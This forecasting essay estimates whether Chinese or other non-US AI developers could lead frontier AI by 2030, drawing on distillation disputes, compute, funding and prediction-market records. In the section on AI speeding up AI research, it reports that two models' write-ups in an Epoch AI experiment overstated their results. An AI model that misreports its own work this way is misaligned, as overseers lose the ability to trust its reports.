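Tang was certain that a new paradigm would appear in 2026 and hoped that Z.ai would find it. If discoveries are proportional to compute, Chinese companies have about a 10 percent chance of finding the next paradigm first. If they are proportional to the number of top researchers, the chance is about 40 percent. The lower estimate is probably more accurate, because testing new ideas takes many experiments, which require compute. The company that finds the paradigm first might also lead only briefly, as OpenAI did for four months with reasoning models.

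### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the useful answers and adjusts the student to make the same text more probable. In mathematical terms, training lowers

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the next piece of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that piece given everything before it. The sum runs over the whole answer.

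Developers everywhere use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict training rival models on their outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 to produce training material in other languages.

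#### The accusations and the replies

In September 2026 the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Froman interviews Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says the three leading American companies have made similar accusations. McGuire describes campaigns of hundreds of thousands or millions of queries, and adds that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Claude Fable.

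Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not answer Reuters' questions about their research.

Kimi K3 calling itself Claude is some evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs, but it is not conclusive. The internet contains many of Claude's answers, so a model could pick up the name from ordinary training data. The similarity in writing style is somewhat better evidence, but it doesn't show how much capability the model gained along with the style.

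#### How much it contributes

One US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody outside the companies can settle the disagreement, because that would require training the same model with and without the disputed data.

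Moonshot released Kimi K3 five weeks after Claude Fable 5 came out, which is too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Answers from Fable 5 could therefore have shaped only the last stages of K3's training, although answers from older models could have helped earlier. K3's weakness in hacking fits The Decoder's suggestion that it learned partly from Claude.

American companies improved their safeguards against distillation in 2026, and someone familiar with Z.ai partly blamed those safeguards for a delay to its next flagship model. This evidence is thin because the source was anonymous and new chip restrictions came at about the same time. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely. If better safeguards add one month to the lag, the random walk used earlier lowers the estimate from 11 percent to about 9. Since the safeguards may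 not hold until 2030, subtracting one point is enough.

#### What a leader could not distil

A company that reached first place would have no better model to learn from. It would have to replace at least three things:

- **Good examples of difficult work.** Suppose a company's own model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and a stronger model solves it half the time. The company needs about 200 attempts to get one correct example by itself, but only about two if it can ask the stronger model.
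- **Ways to check answers.** Z.ai has begun to build these. Tang said that GLM-4.5 failed to program a complete game, so the company collected many programming environments in which a computer can test whether the code works.
- **A research direction.** Followers can see which abilities the leader has achieved. A leader has to spend chips on ideas that may fail.

Distillation can bring a company close to the frontier without giving it any of these. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying heavily on it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

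### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do more of the research, each model could help its developer build the next one sooner. This acceleration alone doesn't mean that the leader's lead in months must grow. If the follower speeds up in the same way five months later, it stays five months behind, although each month now represents more capability.

The follower falls further behind if its research speeds up less than the leader's. Suppose the leader starts to make two months of today's progress every month, while the follower makes 1.5. After a year, the distance between them has grown from five to 11 months of today's progress. The leader covered that distance in its last 5.5 months, so the backward-looking gap has hardly changed. But the follower needs 7.3 months to cover it at its own pace, so the forward-looking gap has grown more.

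Automating AI research would probably speed up a Chinese company less than an American one, because AI systems that do research run on chips. As these systems take over more of the work, compute will matter more and human researchers, one of China's strengths, will matter less. American companies can also use their best models internally before releasing them.

The evidence that this has begun is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Citing a securities filing, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

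More code does not mean equally faster progress. If coding takes up a share *f* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 45, the factor is only 1.4, because the other 70 percent of the work takes as long as before. Much of that work is waiting for experiments. Anthropic's 26 percent figure also relies on ratings by its own models.

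METR's evidence is stronger because it comes from testing what models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But these tasks have clearer goals than most research.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the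 effect appeared very recently or is still too small to show up in the index.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether two models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. It gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

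As of late 2026, AI seems to speed up programming greatly, help somewhat with research as a whole and still rarely invent important methods. That could change well before 2030, given how quickly METR's measurements are rising. Faster AI research would probably favour the side with more chips, so it is reasonable to subtract about two points from the chance that a non-US company leads.

### Funding, revenue and state support

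Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Fortune report on its securities filing. Z.ai raised $560 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which equals about three days of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. Moonshot had raised just over $1 billion by the end of 2025, according to Sheehan and Zhuang.

National totals show a similar imbalance. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index put 2024 private investment in AI companies at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out what large companies such as Google and ByteDance spend from their own profits.

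The Chinese state makes up part of the difference. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimates that government guidance funds, which combine public and private money, invest about $16 billion a year in companies with some connection to AI. The US government budgeted $11.2 billion for AI and computing research in 2025. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, much more than either sum. The Chinese funds also divide their money among many companies.

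State funding can continue when private investors lose interest, and officials can direct it to a weak point such as chipmaking. By February 2023, China's main semiconductor fund owned shares in at least 74 companies. If Beijing concentrated its support on one or two AI developers, they could afford much larger training runs, but the shortage of advanced chips would still limit what they could buy.

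Money needs no separate adjustment. It affects capability mostly by paying for chips and researchers, and the estimate already allows for both.

### Events that could slow only the American side

An American setback would do little for a Chinese company unless it slowed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together.

#### Regulation

A new law could affect all three at once. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

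Rivalry with China makes strict US limits on AI less likely. McGuire argues that while Chinese companies remain close behind, it will be very hard politically to pass rules that let China catch up. A serious accident could change this quickly. China also regulates AI, but Recorded Future expects China's rules to delay public products more than frontier research.

#### A pause

American companies could also slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. A limit that Chinese companies also accepted would not by itself give either side an advantage.

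If only the American companies stopped training stronger models, a Chinese company could take much longer than five months to catch up. Chinese developers needed more than nine months to beat o3, even with newer American models to learn from. The American companies would therefore probably still lead after a six-month pause, but they could lose that lead if the pause lasted a year or more.

#### Withheld releases

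Only public models count under the recommended wording, so a Chinese company could win without having the strongest model. If the three American companies each kept their best models private for eight months and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a Chinese developer five months behind would have the best public model. American companies already restrict access to some models because of those models' hacking abilities, but they have usually released a version with safeguards to everyone else.

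#### A fall in investment

American developers depend on investors' confidence more than they did a few years ago. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, and the company has committed to spend about $895 billion. If growth slows much further, the company may have to cancel some of that spending.

A crash would narrow the gap less than the size of these commitments suggests. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and Google could pay for research from its advertising business. Chinese start-ups would also find it harder to raise money. The largest effect would come several years later, when American companies had fewer new chips than they had planned.

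#### The effect on the estimate

A reasonable guess is a 10 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, one of these events sets back all three American leaders by about a year compared with their Chinese rivals. In that case, the chance of a Chinese lead on a fixed date might be 40 percent instead of 11. It would not be higher because Chinese companies would have fewer new American advances to copy. The possibility therefore adds

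0.10 × (40 − 11) = 2.9

or about three percentage points. A forecaster who has already raised the estimate for a loss of investors' confidence should add less.

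## Companies outside the United States and China

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, is the strongest model from outside the United States and China (Downing 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). It is about a year behind the frontier, compared with about five months for the best Chinese models. Developers in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Israel and the Gulf states are therefore probably more than a year behind.

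### Mistral

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports a score of 26 points for Mistral's Large 4 on the current Artificial Analysis index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version of the index in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. If the 12-point gap between those two models corresponds to a lag of five months, Mistral's position 32 points behind Claude corresponds to a lag of about 13 months.

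A second comparison gives a similar result. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Large 4 scores six points below GLM-5.2's successor, so it may be roughly level with GLM-5.2. In that case, it was almost 11 months behind GPT-5.2 when Mistral published the weights. Both methods are crude, and a plausible range for the lag is nine to 16 months.

Mistral used to be closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2* gives that model, from July 2024, a score of 128 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released a month earlier. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9, which was 11.9 points below OpenAI's o3 at 146.8, according to Epoch AI.

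Mistral does better in some skills than its overall score suggests. The company reports that Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the ranking doesn't show which model is most skilled.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips at a site that uses only 10 megawatts, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that the training took about two months. Mistral has also borrowed €722 million to buy 13,800 chips (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). If each of these is equivalent to two and a half H100s, the purchase comes to about 35,000 H100-equivalents.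 OpenAI had about 50 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has bought more since.

The formula in the section on compute converts a ratio of 50 into a lag of 34 months. Mistral's actual lag is about a third of that, so Mistral, like the Chinese companies, makes up for much of its shortage with efficient methods and other developers' published work.

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. The €3 billion would cover less than a month of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026.

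Mistral hopes to have up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a large data center in Tennessee, a gigawatt would run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Newer chips will do more with the same power. But Mistral is selling the capacity to customers such as ASML before building it (Stanciuc, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, 2026), so only part of it will be available for training.

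### Developers in other countries

Most of the other developers concentrate on their own languages or on businesses that want to keep their data private, and aren't trying to build the world's most capable model. The table draws mainly on Axios.

| Country | Developer | Models | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Preferred Networks | PLaMo | Finance, healthcare and manufacturing |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Fugu Ultra | Combining other companies' models |
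| Japan | Rakuten | Rakuten AI | Japanese speakers |
| South Korea | Naver | HyperCLOVA X | The Korean market |
| Canada | Cohere | Command A+ | Private systems for businesses |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Jamba | Long business documents |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon | Arabic and small devices |

South Korea has the best access to chips. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and companies over several years. Naver's share was about 60,000, equivalent to roughly 150,000 H100s, which is four times what Mistral's loan pays for. The rest goes to the government and three industrial groups, which also want chips for factories and cars.

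In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each. Cohere and Sakana depend on private investors and have raised far less than Mistral. Investors valued Cohere at about $7 billion in 2025, a third of Mistral's current valuation.

Sakana claims that Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos models by using American companies' models as interchangeable parts. Such a system could score higher than any model it uses, so a Japanese company could rank first without training a frontier model. A forecasting question should rule this out by requiring the company to have trained the main model itself.

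### A new method from a small laboratory

To take the lead with a new method, a company in Mistral's position would need one worth about a year of progress, or 14 points on the ECI. OpenAI's reasoning models show that a single idea can have an effect of this size. GPT-4o scored about 130 in November 2024, and o1 scored about 143 a month later. But OpenAI was already near the frontier and had plenty of chips to develop the idea.

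Small laboratories outside the United States have made several of the field's most important discoveries. Researchers in Toronto built AlexNet in 2012, and two years later researchers in Montreal developed attention, a way for a model to pick out the relevant words in a text. Google gained most from both, buying the company that AlexNet's creators had founded and designing the Transformer around attention. No such laboratory has yet turned a discovery into the world's most capable general model.

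Some well-known researchers have started new companies in Europe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to develop systems that learn mainly by trial and error. Because their approaches differ from the leading companies', they can't catch up just by copying, but one of them could find something the leaders have missed.

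The laboratory would also have to keep the method secret and stay independent. Even then, its lead might be short. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, but no later model has led for much longer than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that a company in this group takes the lead through a new method at some time in the next five years. If the lead lasts three months, the chance that it covers a particular day is about

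3 percent × 3/60 = 0.15 percent

If it lasts a year, the result is 0.6 percent. A reasonable middle figure is 0.4 percent.

### State money and large data centres

A government or sovereign fund could try to buy the computing power that a small company lacks. OpenAI could have the equivalent of 15 million H100s by the end of 2027. An Nvidia B300 has the computing power of two to three H100s, so at $40,000 per B300, matching OpenAI would cost $200 billion to $300 billion for the chips alone. The sovereign funds of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia together manage more than $2 trillion and could afford this, but it would be an enormous bet on one industry.

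Even with the money, the buyer would need American export licences for millions of chips, and the US government is unlikely to grant them to a company that threatens to overtake American companies. The buyer would also have to recruit hundreds of experienced researchers and finish the data centres by about 2029 to train a leading model by 2031.

So far Gulf money has mostly strengthened American companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns shares in OpenAI, and G42 agreed in 2025 to build a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use.

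European governments are spending much less. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead Mistral's latest funding round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*), and the Commission has proposed several AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Mistral has asked France to reserve cheap electricity for European AI companies because it considers control of infrastructure one of Europe's few advantages (Chang, 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*).

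Demand for an independent supplier is growing. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Mistral reports that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry about losing access to closed models (Nolan). Another suspension could persuade European governments to spend far more. However, these customers mainly need a model that nobody can switch off, which is easier to provide than the world's best model.

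Airbus is the closest precedent. European governments supported it from 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing 33 years later, in 2003. In AI, Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It was the largest open-weight model at the time and led a popular ranking of such models, but it was weaker than GPT-4, and the institute did not stay near the top.

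There may be a 3 percent chance that a state in this group funds a large enough project in time and gets the chips. If the project then had a 10 percent chance of leading on a given date, this route would add 0.3 percentage points to the overall chance.

### Moving or selling an American leader

A non-US company could also lead without anyone catching up, if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google moved its headquarters abroad or a foreign company bought it. Under the recommended question, the company's existing models would then count as non-US.

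The June directive shows why an American company might want to leave, but moving would probably not help. Most of its staff and data centres would still be in the United States, and the government could restrict the transfer of its models. Cloud providers and chip suppliers would remain under American law.

A foreign buyer of a leading US AI company would need a great deal of money. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, before much of its recent growth. The buyer would also need government approval, because a committee of US agencies reviews foreign purchases for national security risks and the president can block them. In 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm for $117 billion. Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, but only after giving the US government a special share that lets it veto moving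 US Steel's headquarters from Pittsburgh.

Large American technology companies have come under foreign control before. Lucent merged with Alcatel to form a company based in Paris, but Lucent was already in decline by then. No American company seems to have left the United States while it led a technology that the US government considered vital to national security.

A 0.5 percent chance that one of the three companies moves or changes hands by 2031 seems generous. That company would have perhaps a 40 percent chance of leading on the chosen date, so this route adds 0.2 percentage points.

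Companies move to the United States or come under American ownership more often than the reverse. Google bought DeepMind, for example, and Broadcom moved its legal home from Singapore to the United States soon after Trump blocked its bid for Qualcomm. If a European laboratory made a major discovery, an American company might buy the laboratory before it could take the lead.

### Google DeepMind in London

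Google's researchers in London are more likely to make the decisive advances than any independent company in this group is to lead. If Google has a 30 percent chance of being the leading developer on a given date, and in that case there is a one in three chance that its London researchers supplied the most important ideas, the combined chance is about 10 percent. Both figures are guesses, but the London researchers have a strong record. DeepMind developed AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold there.

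This 10 percent doesn't count toward the estimate, because Google would still own the model. A DeepMind model would count as non-US only if Alphabet sold the laboratory or let it become independent. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more autonomy, but the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. An independent DeepMind would lose its automatic access to Google's chips and money.

Google DeepMind's staff can leave, however, as David Silver and Arthur Mensch, now Mistral's chief executive, did. London's experienced researchers therefore make a new non-US competitor somewhat more likely. The 3 percent assumed for new methods already includes this possibility.

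### The chance for the whole group

The three routes add up to a 0.9 percent chance of leading on a single date between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. The random walk used for China provides a rough check. With a gap of 12 months, a typical yearly change of four months and no drift, Mistral would have a 7 percent chance of leading after four years. Adding a weak pull towards its usual gap (*k* = 0.25) lowers the chance to about 1 percent. The same pull gives a Chinese company a 17 percent chance, close to the starting figure of 15 percent, so the 1 percent result is the better one to compare with the 0.9 percent estimate.

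A reasonable estimate is that companies outside the United States and China have a combined 1 percent chance of leading frontier AI in three to five years, with a range of 0.5 to 2 percent. The chance is small because any of them would have to overtake the Chinese companies as well as the three American leaders, with much less compute than either group. If one of them developed a new method, rivals could copy it or buy the company, and a state that backed one would still need chips that the US government controls.

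A company outside the United States and China has some chance of leading because a new company can take the lead within five years. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and ranked first on the ECI in July 2026. Few forecasters in 2021 would have named it as a future leader. It did, however, have American investors and easy access to chips, which a company in Paris or Abu Dhabi would find harder to get.

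## Forecasts already made and how they have fared

Very few people have publicly put a number on the chance that a Chinese company will lead AI around 2030. The best-known estimate is the one Lin Junyang gave in Beijing. Prediction markets cover similar events only over months, and most analysts use words instead of probabilities. Enough forecasts have resolved to check the suspicion that forecasters keep underestimating China, but not enough to settle it.

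### The Beijing panel

At the end of the discussion on 10 January 2026, Li Guangmi asked how likely it was that "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team" (ChinaTalk's translation) in three to five years, and what it would take for China to go from following to leading.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent first called the chance "quite high". Yao attached conditions, including better lithography machines, software for Chinese chips and business customers who pay well. The most important was having more people willing to work on unproven ideas. Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked which company was most likely to lead the next paradigm if one appeared by 2027. Yao named OpenAI, according to Geopolitechs.

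When Li asked him for a number, Lin put the chance at 20 percent and said that even this was very optimistic. He had called it "a dangerous question" because speakers at such events aren't supposed to discourage the audience. American compute, he said, might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times, and OpenAI and others were putting much of theirs into next-generation research, while his own team had little left after serving customers. He saw some hope in scarcity, because teams that are short of chips have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together, while teams with plenty don't bother.

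Many news reports gave Lin's estimate as "less than 20 percent", but it is 20 percent in both translated transcripts. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* used the lower figure and also changed the event to a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic. The difference in the figures is small, but Lin called the estimate optimistic and so probably believes the chance is a little lower. A fair reading of Lin's view is 10 to 20 percent.

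The other two panellists gave no number. Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese applications such as WeChat became world leaders. This is a good argument that Chinese companies will make excellent AI products, but it has little bearing on who trains the most capable model. Tang Jie of Z.ai conceded that China was behind in research, especially in company laboratories. He put his hopes in younger researchers who take risks, government help that would give people like Lin more time for new ideas, and persistence.

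Yao and Lin may disagree less than it seems. Suppose Yao thinks a Chinese company has a 50 percent chance of leading if China solves its lithography problem in time, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If the chance of solving the problem in time is 10 percent, the overall chance is

0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 10 = 14 percent

Yao could reasonably call the 50 percent "quite high" and still agree with Lin about the total. These figures are invented, but a low chance of solving the problem is plausible, since Epoch AI thinks China won't have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

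All the panellists had an interest in the answer. Tang's company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, where it and another start-up, MiniMax, raised more than $1 billion that week. Yao was making his first public appearance for Tencent. Optimism helps a company attract investors and staff, while pessimism about chips can support a request for help. Li closed the panel by calling for more money and compute for Chinese AI. Lin's number deserves some extra weight because he had an incentive to give a higher one at such an event.

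The date of the forecast also matters, because the panel met when the measured gap was near its widest since early 2025, six months before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Lin might have given a higher number in July 2026 and a lower one in November, after the new American releases.

### Market prices before and after Kimi K3

Traders have never thought it likely that a Chinese model would reach first place on Arena's text board within the year.

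| Date | Contract | Price of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First before 2026 (Robinhood) | 3 percent |
| April 2026 | First during 2026 (Kalshi) | 16 percent |
| May 2026 | First by 31 December (Polymarket) | 9 percent |
| June 2026 | First during 2026 (Kalshi) | 10 percent |

Polymarket's *中国的人工智能模型会在6月30日之前排名第一吗?* covered a shorter period and stood at 2 percent in May for a Chinese model in first place by 30 June.

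A difference of a few points between these prices means very little. Kalshi's contract is stricter than Polymarket's, so it should be cheaper, but in June it was slightly more expensive than Polymarket's had been in May.

One reason is thin trading. Between 2 April and the middle of May, people traded only $10,052 on Polymarket's year-end contract. Orrery (2026), a site that tracks such markets, recorded a price of 8 percent on 18 May, unchanged from the day before and down half a percentage point from a week earlier. In a market this small, one person with a few hundred dollars may be able to shift the price.

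Prices for unlikely outcomes also tend to stay too high because correcting them earns so little. A trader who thinks the true chance is 7 percent can buy "No" for 91 cents in mid-May and expect to get back 93 cents on average in January, a gain of 2.2 percent in seven and a half months. A savings account that pays 4 percent a year would earn 2.5 percent in the same time, without the risk of losing everything. Unless the exchange pays interest on the position, this trader will stay out, so the price can stay at 9 percent even if most traders believe the chance is 7 percent or less.

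More trading would help, but the amount of money is an imperfect guide to the quality of a price. In a set of contracts on who would have the best model at the end of 2025, people traded $4.2 million on Google, which won, and $8.7 million on Microsoft, which was never a serious contender, according to Accrue's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?*

Kimi K3 came ninth on the text board, so it did not decide any of these contracts. Even so, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year".

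Traders in narrower contracts seem to have been less impressed. One Kalshi contract is for the best coding score on LiveBench on 31 December 2026. LiveBench's organisers regularly rewrite its questions so that models can't memorise the answers. In late August traders were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, and nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). K3 was ninth on the benchmark with 81.45 points, compared with 85.99 for Claude Fable 5. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic only a 35 percent chance, OpenAI 37 percent, and companies without a contract 9.5 percent.

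In mid-October, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70 percent chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23 percent, Meta 3.5 percent and OpenAI less than 1 percent, 商傳媒 reported. This left about 3 percent for all other companies, including every Chinese one. The forecast covered less than three weeks, and Chinese models were doing well on other rankings at the time. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board, so a Chinese company would have needed a much better model within six weeks to win any of the contracts for 2026.

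### Why a price for months does not give a price for years

Polymarket's 9 percent covered seven and a half months, and five years contain eight such periods. If the chance were the same in each, the chance of a Chinese lead at some time in five years would be

1 − 0.91⁸ = 53 percent

The same method turns Kalshi's April price of 16 percent into about 70 percent. A seven-point gap over a few months becomes a 17-point gap over five years, even though much of it may be noise from a thin market.

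Multiplying the periods together also assumes that traders know the rate, which they don't. Suppose half of them think that Chinese companies are almost level and have a 17 percent chance of leading in each period, while the other half think that the chip shortage will hold them back and put the chance at 1 percent. The average is still 9 percent, but over eight periods the optimists' view implies a 77 percent chance and the pessimists' view 8 percent. Those average 43 percent, ten points below the simple calculation. Later periods add little under either view, because a Chinese company will probably have led already if the optimists are right and is unlikely to lead in any period if the pessimists are right.

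Traders in a short contract also know a good deal about the period it covers. In May they could guess which companies would release a large model before December and roughly how strong it would be. Nobody can make the same guesses about 2030, when the November rule on rented chips and Huawei's new factories will matter much more than any release schedule.

The largest problem is that these contracts pay out if a company leads Arena's text board at any time, however briefly. Assuming a constant rate, Polymarket's price implies a 45 percent chance that a Chinese company will lead at some time in four years. The formula for takeovers and spells in the section on wording converts this to a 13 percent chance of leading on the final day if each lead lasts a year, but about 1 percent if each lasts a month. Market prices are therefore compatible with almost any low estimate for a fixed date, and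 a forecaster who cites them to support one is relying mostly on an assumption about how long a lead will last.

### What analysts have predicted

Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats, judged in May 2025 that China was "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States in AI by 2030. It expected a close race in which Chinese models might be better at times or in some fields. Its forecast covered funding, talent and the use of AI across the economy as well as models, and the company assumed that American developers would keep up their pace.

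US intelligence agencies use "unlikely" for probabilities from 20 to 45 percent, which can be higher than most readers expect. If Recorded Future's analysts used the word that way, they were more optimistic about China than Lin was, but if they used it as people do in conversation, they may have meant 10 percent.

Kimi K3's win in front-end coding fits Recorded Future's prediction that Chinese models would sometimes lead in particular fields. Recorded Future also reasonably estimated the lag at three to six months. It said the lag was shortening, but on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) the lag grew over the following eight months and then shrank again. The AI Futures Project's forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028 has held up so far, although two years remain.

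The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, made a bolder prediction in October 2025: a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard within a year. A year later, the report graded this a "Hit" because K3 had come first on Arena's front-end board, but acknowledged that this was not an overall or lasting lead.

The "Hit" grade is too generous. Before K3's release, State of AI had excluded wins on narrow tasks, and by that standard the prediction failed. A reader who sees only the grade would wrongly conclude that someone had correctly forecast a Chinese company taking the lead.

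The State of AI Report publishes its whole prediction record, which few analysts do. Of 59 predictions graded since 2018, it counts 31 as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses. The 53 percent hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions come without probabilities. It would be impressive for events that most people thought had a 10 percent chance and poor for events that everyone expected.

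### Questions that have resolved

Metaculus forecasters correctly expected China to join the leading group. The 136 people who answered dschwarz and will_aldred's question gave an 83 percent chance that China would have a frontier laboratory before 2026, and the question resolved as "Yes" 19 months before the deadline. The forecast's Brier score is (0.83 − 1)², or about 0.03, which is very good.

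RAND's forecasters did much worse on whether a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three within a year of October 2024. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), the crowd forecast was 28 percent at the end of October and 24 percent about three weeks later. The question resolved as "Yes" on 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024) gives the final crowd forecast as 30 percent. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, and 24 percent would have scored 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

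The 88 people who took part were more accurate than the site's average, so the miss was not due to weak forecasters. The result was also clear, with R1 trailing only two of Google's Gemini models and ranking above OpenAI's o1 series, according to the South China Morning Post. The crowd's forecast had hardly changed even in the three days between R1's release and its ranking.

Analysts expected a Chinese model to match Claude Fable 5 in early 2027. Kimi K3 came out months before then, but it scored below Fable 5 on the ECI. Although experts have underestimated China before, this forecast may turn out to be about right.

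Forecasts that a Chinese company would not reach first place have a much better record. Late in 2025, the market price implied a 3 percent chance that a Chinese model would lead Arena's text board that year. The price for June 2026 implied a 2 percent chance. No Chinese model led by either date, but these were easy questions because little time remained in each case. Which American company would lead has been harder to predict. OpenAI held first place in December 2024, when Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) asked who would lead the following November, but Google held it at the end of 2025.

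### Whether forecasters underrate China

Two resolved questions about catching up are weak evidence that crowds generally underestimate Chinese companies. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking it equally likely that the crowds are accurate on average or that Chinese companies reach such milestones about twice as often as the crowds expect. A "Yes" on RAND's question had a 30 percent chance if the crowds are accurate and a 60 percent chance if they are biased, so the result is twice as likely under bias. Metaculus' 83 percent can't double, but if bias means the true chance was 95 percent, that result is 1.14 times as likely under bias. Together the two results multiply the odds of bias by about 2.3, which raises its probability from 50 to 70 percent.

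A third or fourth resolved question could easily reverse this. The choice of questions also matters, because people tend to remember surprises such as R1 and forget milestones that Chinese companies missed. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only as "Yes", so a count of resolved questions of this kind in 2027 will include too many successes. The Metaculus and RAND questions avoid this problem because their original deadlines have passed.

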